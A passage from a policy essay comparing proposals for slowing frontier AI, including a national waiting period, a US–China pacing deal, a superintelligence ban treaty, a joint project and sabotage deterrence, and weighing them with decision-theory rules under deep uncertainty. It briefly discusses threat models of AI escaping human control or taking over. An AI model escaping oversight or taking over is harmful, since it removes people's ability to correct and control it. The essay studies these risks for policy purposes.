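Amodei's proposed speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, longer than the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports. Congress would have to define several terms to write it into law.

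The law would need to define "significantly more capable". If officials compared each model only with the one before, a company could make ten small upgrades and never have to wait. Officials could instead compare each model with the last one that completed a waiting period. Congress would also have to specify when the waiting period starts, because companies often keep training a model after they begin using it. It would also need to define which work counts as improving the next model. Anthropic's own rule still allows safety and security research, but a better way of grading a model's answers can make the model both safer and more capable. The law should probably also stop a company from training an older model on the new one's answers and using the older model instead.

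A waiting period limits how often AI can improve itself, but not how much it improves each time. However fast research becomes, a company that must wait 60 days can start using a significantly better model to develop the next one at most six times a year. With a 90-day wait, the maximum is four.

A limit on American companies alone could use up their lead over China. Suppose a new generation takes four months to build and the wait adds a full two or three months. American companies would then lose four or five months a year to a rival that kept its old pace. Amodei estimates that Chinese developers are six to twelve months behind, so the lead would last about one to three years. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take much longer.

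The loss would probably be smaller in practice, since companies could continue some of the work with older models and Chinese developers learn partly from American ones. The first year or two gained might also be the most valuable, if safety researchers can solve the easier problems first. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about domestic regulation because a government that seriously enforces a ban usually deters most violations, and an agency can judge a company's safety case without sharing the company's secrets with competitors.

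The president could abuse this law by blocking a company he disliked. When the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June, it cited what the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls "undefined national security concerns". The law also needs political support to pass, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try pacing soon anyway, and warns that they will choose a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

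### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants the United States and China to slow AI development together. It published its proposal, Plan A, on 9 July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The plan is a detailed story in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's *AI 2040* stresses that the story is a recommendation and not a prediction.

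80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan with four principles. Governments would prohibit the rapid self-improvement that automated research could bring. Data centres that train frontier models would publish their methods, while those serving customers could stay private. Several companies in several countries would be allowed to reach similar levels of capability. If the deal collapsed, each side would lose the computing power it had added since signing. To make this possible, rivals could hold kill switches for one another's new data centres, or each country could build in a place where the other could destroy the machines without starting a world war. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

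Under the plan, each member government would regulate its own companies and could check what the other members were doing. The plan estimates that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that states could declare, and that checking them would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as, at its most basic level, an arms control deal.

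Publishing the research would solve a problem that Carlsmith considers one of the hardest in any international agreement. Whoever decides when a new model is safe enough to build needs to see how it works. A neutral agency can do this within one country, but an international agency would employ people from rival countries, so each government would expect its secrets to leak. If everyone published their methods, there would be nothing to leak, but the leading country would have to give up its lead in algorithms, which its security officials would hate.

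A secret project could also use the published methods while ignoring the limits. The plan's answer is that a project running on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. That is convincing for the first few years, but the plan lasts ten. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a project with 1% of the open projects' compute could reach their level in about four years. To prevent this, the limits on research would have to slow algorithmic progress a good deal, or inspectors would have to find nearly all the hidden chips.

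The plan depends on both governments believing that superintelligence is dangerous, and its critics include accelerationists who don't believe this. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" and want people to survive to enjoy the benefits. The two governments could also abuse the plan to keep every other country permanently behind them.

### A ban on superintelligence

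Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Unlike Plan A, a ban doesn't have to include a date for building the technology.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for MIRI. The treaty would forbid anyone to train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed in 2023. Inspectors would monitor training runs above 10²² operations. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored site. Running at 40% of their top speed, 16 of these chips would need about 18 days to carry out 10²²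 operations and five years to carry out 10²⁴, so a group that stayed within the chip limit could hardly exceed the training limit.

The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. This ban is the draft's most intrusive part, because it could apply to a mathematician with a laptop. A government could abuse it by calling any unwelcome work dangerous. Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but say advances in AI could weaken it and the political will doesn't yet exist.

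A delay would also deprive people of whatever a safe superintelligence could have done for them in the meantime, such as curing diseases. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2026 that, if we consider only people alive today, a delay of more than a few years is rarely worthwhile. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. He reasons that if a safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile when it reduces the risk from superintelligence by more than roughly 0.1 to 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies to someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival. Carlsmith expects a delay to pass this test easily for several years, but not necessarily for decades.

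Supporters of a long ban mostly say that safety research will take decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want to use the time to make people more intelligent so that they can solve the safety problem. This would probably take well over a decade, since researchers would first have to learn how to enhance people and then wait for those people to do the work. The ban would therefore have to last much longer than the other proposals require, through many changes of government. Lifland, who works on Plan A, would also accept MIRI's treaty, so the two camps could support the same negotiations.

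### One joint project

Governments could also ban work on advanced AI everywhere except in one project that they run together. Miotti, Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis proposed this in 2023 as the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), whose member states would share the benefits. A joint project would end the race between its members, and its safety researchers could see all of its work.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer comparison for an international AI project than CERN, although people often call the idea a "CERN for AI". CERN's founding convention forbids military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Neither rule suits a project whose product could make one army far stronger than all the others. In the Baruch Plan, the United States proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work, with no veto to protect a country that broke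 the rules. The United States would have kept its own bombs until the system was running, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

Rivals can work together on expensive technology. The United States, China, Russia, the EU, India, Japan and South Korea agreed in 2006 to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. They hoped to start the reactor in about ten years but now expect research to begin in 2034. Slowness might be an advantage for a project intended to move cautiously, but only if no secret competitor was moving faster.

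A joint project would have the worst problem with concentrated power, because the body that decides whether to build a model would also own it. If a faction took over that body, it would face no rival developer. The project could require several states to consent to any major decision and let each of them inspect the training. These protections are useful, but they depend on officials and guards continuing to follow the rules when someone else breaks them.

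### Threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on the threat of sabotage instead of an agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that if one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that no state would try because all of them would know this. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

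Under one proposal, governments would sabotage a rival's AI project if it went too far, and each would rely on its own intelligence services to decide when that had happened. This arrangement needs no treaty, and Carlsmith considers it a serious advantage that it could emerge from ordinary rivalry. But he thinks it looks dangerously unstable, because it fails as soon as a country learns to protect its projects from sabotage. Governments could also misjudge one another, since a data centre that trains a dangerous model can look like one that runs a model for customers. An attack on the wrong one could start a war.

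Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states build data centres far from cities, allow some inspections and make clear in advance what they would attack. These steps would reduce the danger, though inspections would make the arrangement more like a treaty. The precedent of Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor is also discouraging, because Saddam Hussein then expanded his nuclear programme and made it secret. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that adversaries might attack American AI development because they see it as a threat, even if AI could never give the United States the power they fear. It suggests that the United States could lower this risk by showing that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten others.

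### Who would control AI

Carlsmith supports slowing AI down, but his main worry is that doing it collectively could put AI under the control of too few people. This danger is smallest when the slowdown happens within one country. An AI regulator could work like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground aircraft without building them and under whose rules several manufacturers can compete.

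Between countries, it is harder to keep those who enforce the rules separate from those who develop AI. Governments don't trust an international agency with their secrets, so they may merge their projects or let one dominant country impose the rules. Limits on research would also require a surveillance apparatus that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary". Inspectors can count chips without reading anyone's messages, but they would have to watch researchers very closely to be confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms.

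The objection that these proposals concentrate power is most serious for the joint project, followed by a ban that one country enforces through military superiority. It also applies to MIRI's treaty because of the research ban. Plan A handles it better because several companies would keep building models and everyone could see their methods, but two governments would still decide how capable those models could be. A national law concentrates less power, and disclosure concentrates the least. Threats of sabotage create no central authority, though they give much power to generals and spies.

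The best reply is that AI can concentrate power even if nobody restrains its development. If the race ends with one company or country far ahead, nobody will have voted for that either. Slower progress would give parliaments and courts more time to prepare, and a government that doubts AI could escape human control might still join a slowdown to prevent a rival from becoming all-powerful. But the extra time only helps if people use it to strengthen parliaments and courts, and a government could instead use it to make itself harder to remove.

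### Losing ground to authoritarian states

Carlsmith thinks some advocates of AI safety are too quick to dismiss the risk that restraint will help authoritarian states. A dictatorship with the best AI might be able to make its rule permanent, which wouldn't be as bad as human extinction but would still be terrible.

A purely national law is the most exposed to this problem, because foreign developers can keep going. An agreement that freezes everyone in place would in principle preserve the leader's advantage, but in practice the followers would probably gain from it, by cheating or because the leader had to share information. Plan A's open research would deliberately erase much of the American lead, and a joint project could do the same. Threats of sabotage could protect a lead or destroy it, depending on who was better at sabotage.

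How much a lost lead matters depends on whether anyone can control superintelligence. If nobody can, being ahead only determines who causes the disaster. If safety is fairly easy, losing the lead could be the main drawback of slowing down. The United States could lose less of its lead by keeping its export controls on chips and chip-making machines while it slows its own companies, as Amodei proposes. But tighter controls might make China less willing to negotiate.

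### A sudden jump after a pause

A pause could also create an overhang, meaning progress that builds up during the pause and arrives all at once when it ends. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* illustrates this with a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on AI progress. Chips would keep improving during the ban, so the first models trained after it could be far more capable than the last ones trained before it, and governments would have no experience with models of intermediate capability.

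How much progress a pause stores up depends on what it stops. At recent rates, frontier developers use five times as much training compute each year, and better algorithms make that compute about three times as effective. Together, these give a 15-fold gain. Suppose a one-year pause stops training, but research on algorithms continues and chips improve by 49% per dollar. The same budget would then buy 1.49 × 3, or about 4.5 times, as much effective compute as before. Measured in doublings, the share of a normal year's progress waiting at the end is

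ln 4.5 / ln 15 ≈ 0.55

If the pause also stops research on algorithms, the share falls to about 15%. But if the research continues and companies keep building data centres at the same pace, nearly all of the year's progress will be available as soon as the pause ends. A ban on training that allows construction to continue is therefore poorly designed.

The post finds no examples of overhang in other technologies. This is only mildly reassuring, since few technologies have stopped everywhere while their ingredients kept improving. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that progress also drives further progress, so an industry that has paused is unlikely to catch up completely. For instance, companies without new models to sell would probably attract less money for chips. The page also discusses whether two years of steady progress are much better than two years of nothing followed by a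 jump of the same size. Steady progress gives people a chance to adapt to each new model and study it, but a late jump gives safety researchers two more years to study the models they already have.

The objection is strongest against a ban that collapses suddenly. MIRI's treaty would reduce the overhang by limiting research, but the monitored chips would still exist. Plan A would reduce it further, because each side would lose the data centres it had built since signing. A speed limit creates little overhang, since companies keep building new generations, but more slowly. felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends moving slowly through the range of capabilities where safety work does the most good, and proposes taxes that governments can adjust as the evidence changes. Such taxes would avoid ending all the limits at once, but officials would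 have to recognise the critical range when AI reached it.

### Safeguards against abuse

Carlsmith suggests that institutions for restraining AI should have sunset clauses, which end their powers on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew them. He also suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and requiring transparency.

Sunset clauses limit powers less than they appear to, because legislatures can renew the powers. When Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, it set 16 of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. It later extended them briefly and made 14 of them permanent in 2006. If an AI treaty had a sunset clause, each side could also prepare to start racing the day the treaty expired. It would be safer to give the powers to watch researchers an early expiry date and to phase out the limits on training gradually.

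Nuclear inspection shows how states can divide control. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency report what they find, a board of 35 governments judges whether a country has broken its obligations, and only the UN Security Council can impose binding sanctions. No single body can both invent a violation and punish it, but any permanent member of the Council can veto sanctions for a real one. Divided control is least useful in a joint AI project if the states supervising it cannot physically stop its computers.

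With published triggers, everyone would know in advance what allows officials to act. Anthropic's October draft had one that used figures of $1 billion and 50 casualties. A fixed trigger can miss dangers that nobody foresaw, and the word "imminent" is open to argument. The trigger for ending a restriction needs the same care. A public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and strong public support. Without an agreed way to measure either, whoever controls the ban could keep it indefinitely or lift it when that suited them.

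### The six proposals compared

| Proposal | Who decides | What it restricts | What triggers action | How anyone checks | Who could abuse it | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | Companies, then courts | Secrecy and careless harm | An incident or a lawsuit | Published reports, court evidence | Companies that hide risks | Dangers give warning and defences keep up |
| National law | Legislature and regulator | Training, release and self-improvement | A new model or a capability threshold | Tests and embedded evaluators | A president or a favoured company | The national lead lasts long enough |
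| Plan A | The US and China, then other members | Rapid self-improvement | Standing limits; collapse of the deal destroys new compute | Declared data centres and open research | The two leading governments | Both fear superintelligence and hidden projects stay small |
| Ban | Treaty members | Large training runs and dangerous research | Fixed compute limits | Chip tracking and monitoring of research | Whoever defines dangerous research | States keep it up for many years |
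| Joint project | Its member states | All advanced AI outside the project | A vote of the members | Shared access inside, inspections outside | Whoever captures the project | Rivals share control and nobody competes in secret |
| Sabotage threats | Each government alone | A rival's bid for dominance | Its own judgement of the rival | Intelligence services | Leaders who want a pretext to attack | States read one another correctly and defences stay weak |

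## Choosing between institutions under deep uncertainty

Light regulation is suitable if AI's dangers come with plenty of warning, but a ban is more suitable if they don't. Nobody knows whether they will, and a government that waits to find out keeps the light regulation it already has. Decision theorists have devised several rules for choosing under such uncertainty, and two people who agree on every fact can still prefer different institutions if they follow different rules.

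### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. People face risk when they know the odds, as a casino does. They face what economists now call Knightian uncertainty when they know what could happen but not how likely it is, as when drawing from an urn that holds red and black balls in unknown proportions.

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described a harder situation, deep uncertainty, in a 2003 book on long-term policy. It arises when the parties to a decision don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely each outcome is, or how good or bad it would be. In the urn example, the players would disagree about whether each draw changes what is left inside and whether red wins.

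Personal probabilities don't help much with collective decisions about AI. Anyone willing to bet has one, since a probability is only a degree of belief, as many statisticians would point out. But a sceptic and an alarmed forecaster have little reason to accept each other's odds, and a parliament that contains both still has to vote without agreed ones.

### Normal technology or rapid self-improvement

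*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, makes the best-developed case against expecting a sudden transformation. The paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. It argues that AI's abilities may grow quickly, but that its effects depend on how fast people change their habits and organisations, and such changes usually take decades.

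In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July conference keynote, Narayanan (2026) defends this framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. The concession is small, since O'Reilly quotes an earlier remark that self-improvement would be no exception. In a September note, Narayanan argued that handing tasks to AI is several steps short of automating research, and even further from an intelligence explosion. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects AI research to go the same way, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the work between those tasks.

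In the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, from 10 November, Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. A month earlier, the economist Quiggin (2026) had estimated in *The Singularity has been postponed* that superhuman AI was 20 years away.

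Forecasts this far apart are one sign of deep uncertainty, and the forecasters' own record is another. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, their scenario of rapid automation. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported little change and somewhat more confidence. METR's estimates then implied that AI was already speeding up research by an amount that the scenario had placed five months later. Even under the most aggressive of the group's models, the chance of this had been less than 4%. An unlikely outcome doesn't prove the models wrong, but a government that had based a policy on August's probabilities would have had to revise its calculations by November.

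The two sides also disagree about how the system works. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that research at Anthropic has sped up but points out that this is evidence only for the first claim. An AI that excels at research might still need years to gather data in other fields. More disclosure might not resolve the disagreement, because METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

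Finally, they fear different things. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI to exploit or dominate others than about AI escaping control. They warned in 2025 that compromise was unlikely to work. Keeping powerful models in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate the market. Spreading open models would help society withstand ordinary misuse, but it could release something nobody can control.

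### Four ways to decide

Suppose a government can choose among four institutions and faces three possible futures: AI advances gradually, AI advances fast and is dangerous, or AI advances fast and is safe but leaves a few people with most of the power. The scores below, out of 100, are invented, and someone with different values would assign different ones.

| Institution | Gradual | Fast and dangerous | Fast and safe, power concentrates |
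|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 90 | 20 | 40 |
| National licensing | 80 | 45 | 55 |
| Verified pacing | 65 | 75 | 60 |
| Joint project | 50 | 80 | 25 |

To find an institution's expected value, multiply each score by the probability of that future and add the results. Someone who gives the gradual future 80% and each fast one 10% would calculate, for light rules,

0.8 × 90 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 78

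which is the highest of the four. With probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, verified pacing comes first with 67.

Maximin and minimax regret both work without probabilities. Maximin picks the institution whose worst score is highest. Minimax regret picks the one whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between an institution's score in a given future and the best score available in that future. The regret for light rules is zero if AI advances gradually, but 60 if the advance is fast and dangerous, because light rules then score 20 and the joint project scores 80.

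| Institution | Expected value at 80/10/10 | Expected value at 50/30/20 | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | **78** | 59 | 20 | 60 |
| National licensing | 74 | 64.5 | 45 | 35 |
| Verified pacing | 65.5 | **67** | **60** | **25** |
| Joint project | 50.5 | 54 | 25 | 40 |

Pacing ranks first under both cautious rules. National licensing ranks second in all four calculations, so people who can't agree on the odds might reasonably settle for it.

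Lempert and colleagues developed a fourth approach, robust decision making. Analysts run a proposed policy through thousands of simulated futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and then change the policy to cope with them. A 2012 US government study of the Colorado River used this approach to find which combinations of low flow and long drought would leave cities and farms short of water. AI lacks the accepted models and century of measurements that were available for the river.

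Even rough probabilities are useful. If the two fast futures are equally likely, light rules have the highest expected value when the probability of the gradual future is above about 67%. Licensing is best between 54% and 67%, and pacing is best below 54%. Opponents who can't agree on an exact probability might still agree on which range it falls in.

Policymakers can also look for a policy that does well whoever is right. The economist Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that safety policy should depend on that question. In September Narayanan wrote that human control could break down if AI improves itself with no people in the loop, and that this would be a better target for regulation than compute thresholds. Lifland and colleagues also fear losing control this way. If Narayanan is right that research will keep needing people, a law requiring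 them to stay involved would barely restrict research. If he is wrong, it could be the most important AI law anyone passes. He hasn't endorsed a pause, however. A company could also satisfy a badly written law by having someone approve decisions they don't understand.

### If the agreement might fail

The scores for verified pacing hold only if the agreement lasts. Suppose the agreement has an even chance of collapsing, perhaps because one country was cheating, and that pacing would then score 60, 10 and 30. Its average scores across the two cases are 62.5, 42.5 and 45. Pacing's worst score is now 42.5, below licensing's 45, and its largest regret is 37.5, above licensing's 35, so licensing becomes the choice under both cautious rules.

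They switch away from pacing once the chance of collapse passes about 46%. Someone who uses expected value with the 50/30/20 probabilities would switch at only 9%, because pacing was barely ahead. A strict follower of maximin would reject pacing as soon as collapse was a realistic possibility, because maximin doesn't average outcomes.

The same test should apply to licensing. Suppose licensing also has an even chance of failing, because a new president stops enforcing it and the country returns to light rules. Its scores become 85, 32.5 and 47.5, and both cautious rules again select pacing. A government therefore needs to know each institution's chance of lasting at least as much as it needs a theory of caution. It can also investigate that chance, for example by testing whether inspectors can find hidden chips.

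### What a brake is worth

A government that isn't ready to slow AI down can still prepare to. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes" and finds the case for it stronger than the case for any particular slowdown. The benefit is option value, meaning what it is worth to keep a course of action available until more is known. A brake is worth building if

N × W × L > C + M

where N is the chance that people will need it, W is the chance that it works when they do, L is the loss it would avoid, C is its cost, and M is the expected harm from its misuse.

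In the invented table, moving from light rules to pacing in the fast and dangerous future raises the score from 20 to 75, so L is 55. Even someone who gives that future only a 10% chance, and the brake only an even chance of working, should value the brake at 0.1 × 0.5 × 55 = 2.75 points. An optimist who prefers light rules today might therefore still support building a brake. But if there is a 5% chance that a government would use it to crush its opponents, at a loss of 50 points, the expected harm is 2.5 points, which leaves only 0.25 points to justify building it.

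The useful and dangerous parts of a brake are partly separable. Governments can train inspectors, register new chips and test ways of verifying a pause before they give anyone the power to order one. These preparations would increase W while adding little to M. They have to come early, because governments can't register chips they have already lost track of.

### Triggers set in advance

An adaptive plan specifies in advance what people will watch and what they will do if it changes. Britain's Environment Agency manages London's flood defences this way. Under its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, officials monitor ten indicators rather than rely on a single forecast of sea level. They schedule major works according to what they find and how long the works take to build. In 2023 they brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to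 2050.

*Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026) explains that companies want stable definitions so that they can plan, but stable rules go out of date. European officials had worked on AI for years, but the popularity of generative AI in late 2022 largely took them by surprise. If regulators publish in advance the conditions that would trigger a change to a rule, the rule can change and companies can still plan for it.

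A trigger has to leave time to act. If the quantity that officials watch doubles every D months, and they need T months to notice and respond, they should set the trigger at

danger level / 2^(T/D)

If a quantity doubles every four months, as METR's time horizons do, a government that needs a year to respond must act when the quantity is at an eighth of the dangerous level. By contrast, the sea rises a few millimetres a year, so the Environment Agency has decades to respond. Acting early also produces more false alarms, and officials who have twice stopped an industry unnecessarily may not be allowed to do it again.

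Knowing what to measure is also hard. The ideal indicator would compare what AI can do with people's capacity to control it, but Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that neither has an agreed measure. A sceptic might promise to support a slowdown if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10% or unemployment above 20%. This would answer Carlsmith's challenge to sceptics to say what would change their minds. But if AI became dangerous inside a laboratory, these figures would probably come too late.

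### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a trigger for AI-driven acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company meets the threshold when it makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its baseline rate. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of this, and progress must seem likely to speed up further. The policy covers acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has observed.

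On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. Taking expectations into account is sensible because evidence of acceleration arrives late. On 26 October the company had warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. But readers can't check the decision, because the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic means or how much acceleration it expects.

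The evidence was too close to the threshold to settle the matter. In August Anthropic estimated an acceleration of less than twofold. METR calculated 1.97-fold from the company's private figures, and most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR's index of benchmark scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, one point short of doubling. No existing measurement is precise enough to detect a one-point difference.

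Anthropic also had mixed motives. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the October filing to mean that self-improvement is the company's core business plan and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) regards an intelligence explosion as one of the promises behind the investment boom. Investors may well have taken the news that Anthropic had met a safety threshold as a good sign.

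The consequences of crossing a threshold can change before anyone reaches it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic's earlier policy matched capability levels with required safeguards. That policy included the promise to pause that the company dropped in February 2026. Meeting the acceleration threshold now leads mainly to closer monitoring of Anthropic's own research, more work on security and alignment, and further reports. The current policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic doesn't commit to following them alone.

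Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an "updated threshold" for automated research among the policy changes since its previous risk report. The change may have been an improvement, and outsiders can see what is different because Anthropic (2026) publishes a marked-up copy of each new version. But they can't prevent a change, because the policy is voluntary. A law could let companies tighten a threshold immediately but require a regulator's consent to loosen one.

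### Whether caution can justify anything

In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi gave an example of what maximin requires. Someone with a dull, badly paid job in New York could take a much better one in Chicago, but would have to fly there. Maximin requires them to stay in New York because the plane might crash, however small the chance, but hardly anyone makes decisions this way.

Whoever lists the possible futures can control which institution is chosen. Suppose we add a future in which pacing scores only 5 because a pandemic strikes that only a more advanced AI could have contained. Maximin now rules out pacing, even if such a pandemic is extremely unlikely. Someone else could add a future in which the licensing authority becomes a dictatorship.

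A stranger fault of minimax regret is that removing an option nobody was going to choose can reverse its ranking of two others. If pacing might collapse but licensing is secure, the largest regret is 60 for light rules and 37.5 for pacing. Without the joint project, these figures fall to 25 and 27.5, so light rules now rank above pacing.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, adapting John Rawls, argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only under certain conditions. The threats must be realistic, and there must be no reliable probabilities for them. The other options must have outcomes that people couldn't accept, and people must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. Frontier AI arguably meets all these conditions except the one about gains, since someone with a fatal illness cares a great deal about how soon AI might help to cure it.

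Maximin alone is therefore a weak argument for slowing AI down. Asking how each step of a proposed disaster would happen is a better safeguard against arbitrary fears. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole chain. That standard should apply equally to an AI takeover, a tyrannical regulator and a pandemic that only better AI could stop.

### What delay costs

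Carlsmith's estimate of how much risk a year's delay must remove assumes that a safe superintelligence would end ordinary deaths, but AI might do much less. If a year's delay postponed treatments that would have prevented 1% of the world's 62 million yearly deaths, about 620,000 more people would die. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save as many lives if it reduced the chance of human extinction by about 0.008 percentage points. If AI would have prevented half of all deaths, the delay would have to reduce that chance by nearly 0.4 points. Nobody can measure reductions this small, so the calculation can't settle the argument, but it shows what someone has to believe to think a delay worthwhile. If safety researchers don't use the year well, just as many people will die and the delay may not reduce the risk at all.

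How much a pause would harm patients also depends on whether they need better models. Before GPT-5 appeared in 2025, 7% of ChatGPT's paying users and fewer than 1% of its free users used OpenAI's more capable reasoning models on a given day, according to Sam Altman's figures, which O'Reilly reports. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that slow adoption is the main obstacle, hospitals could gain a lot from existing models during a pause, and slowing frontier development would do less harm than its critics fear. Governments could also exempt specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

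These measures would reduce the harm caused by waiting but not eliminate it. Carlsmith accepts that restraint could at some point do more harm than good, even while a significant risk of losing control remains. A slowdown that ended only when AI was perfectly safe would go on too long. In the example where AI prevents 1% of deaths, about 52,000 people would die for every unnecessary month of delay.
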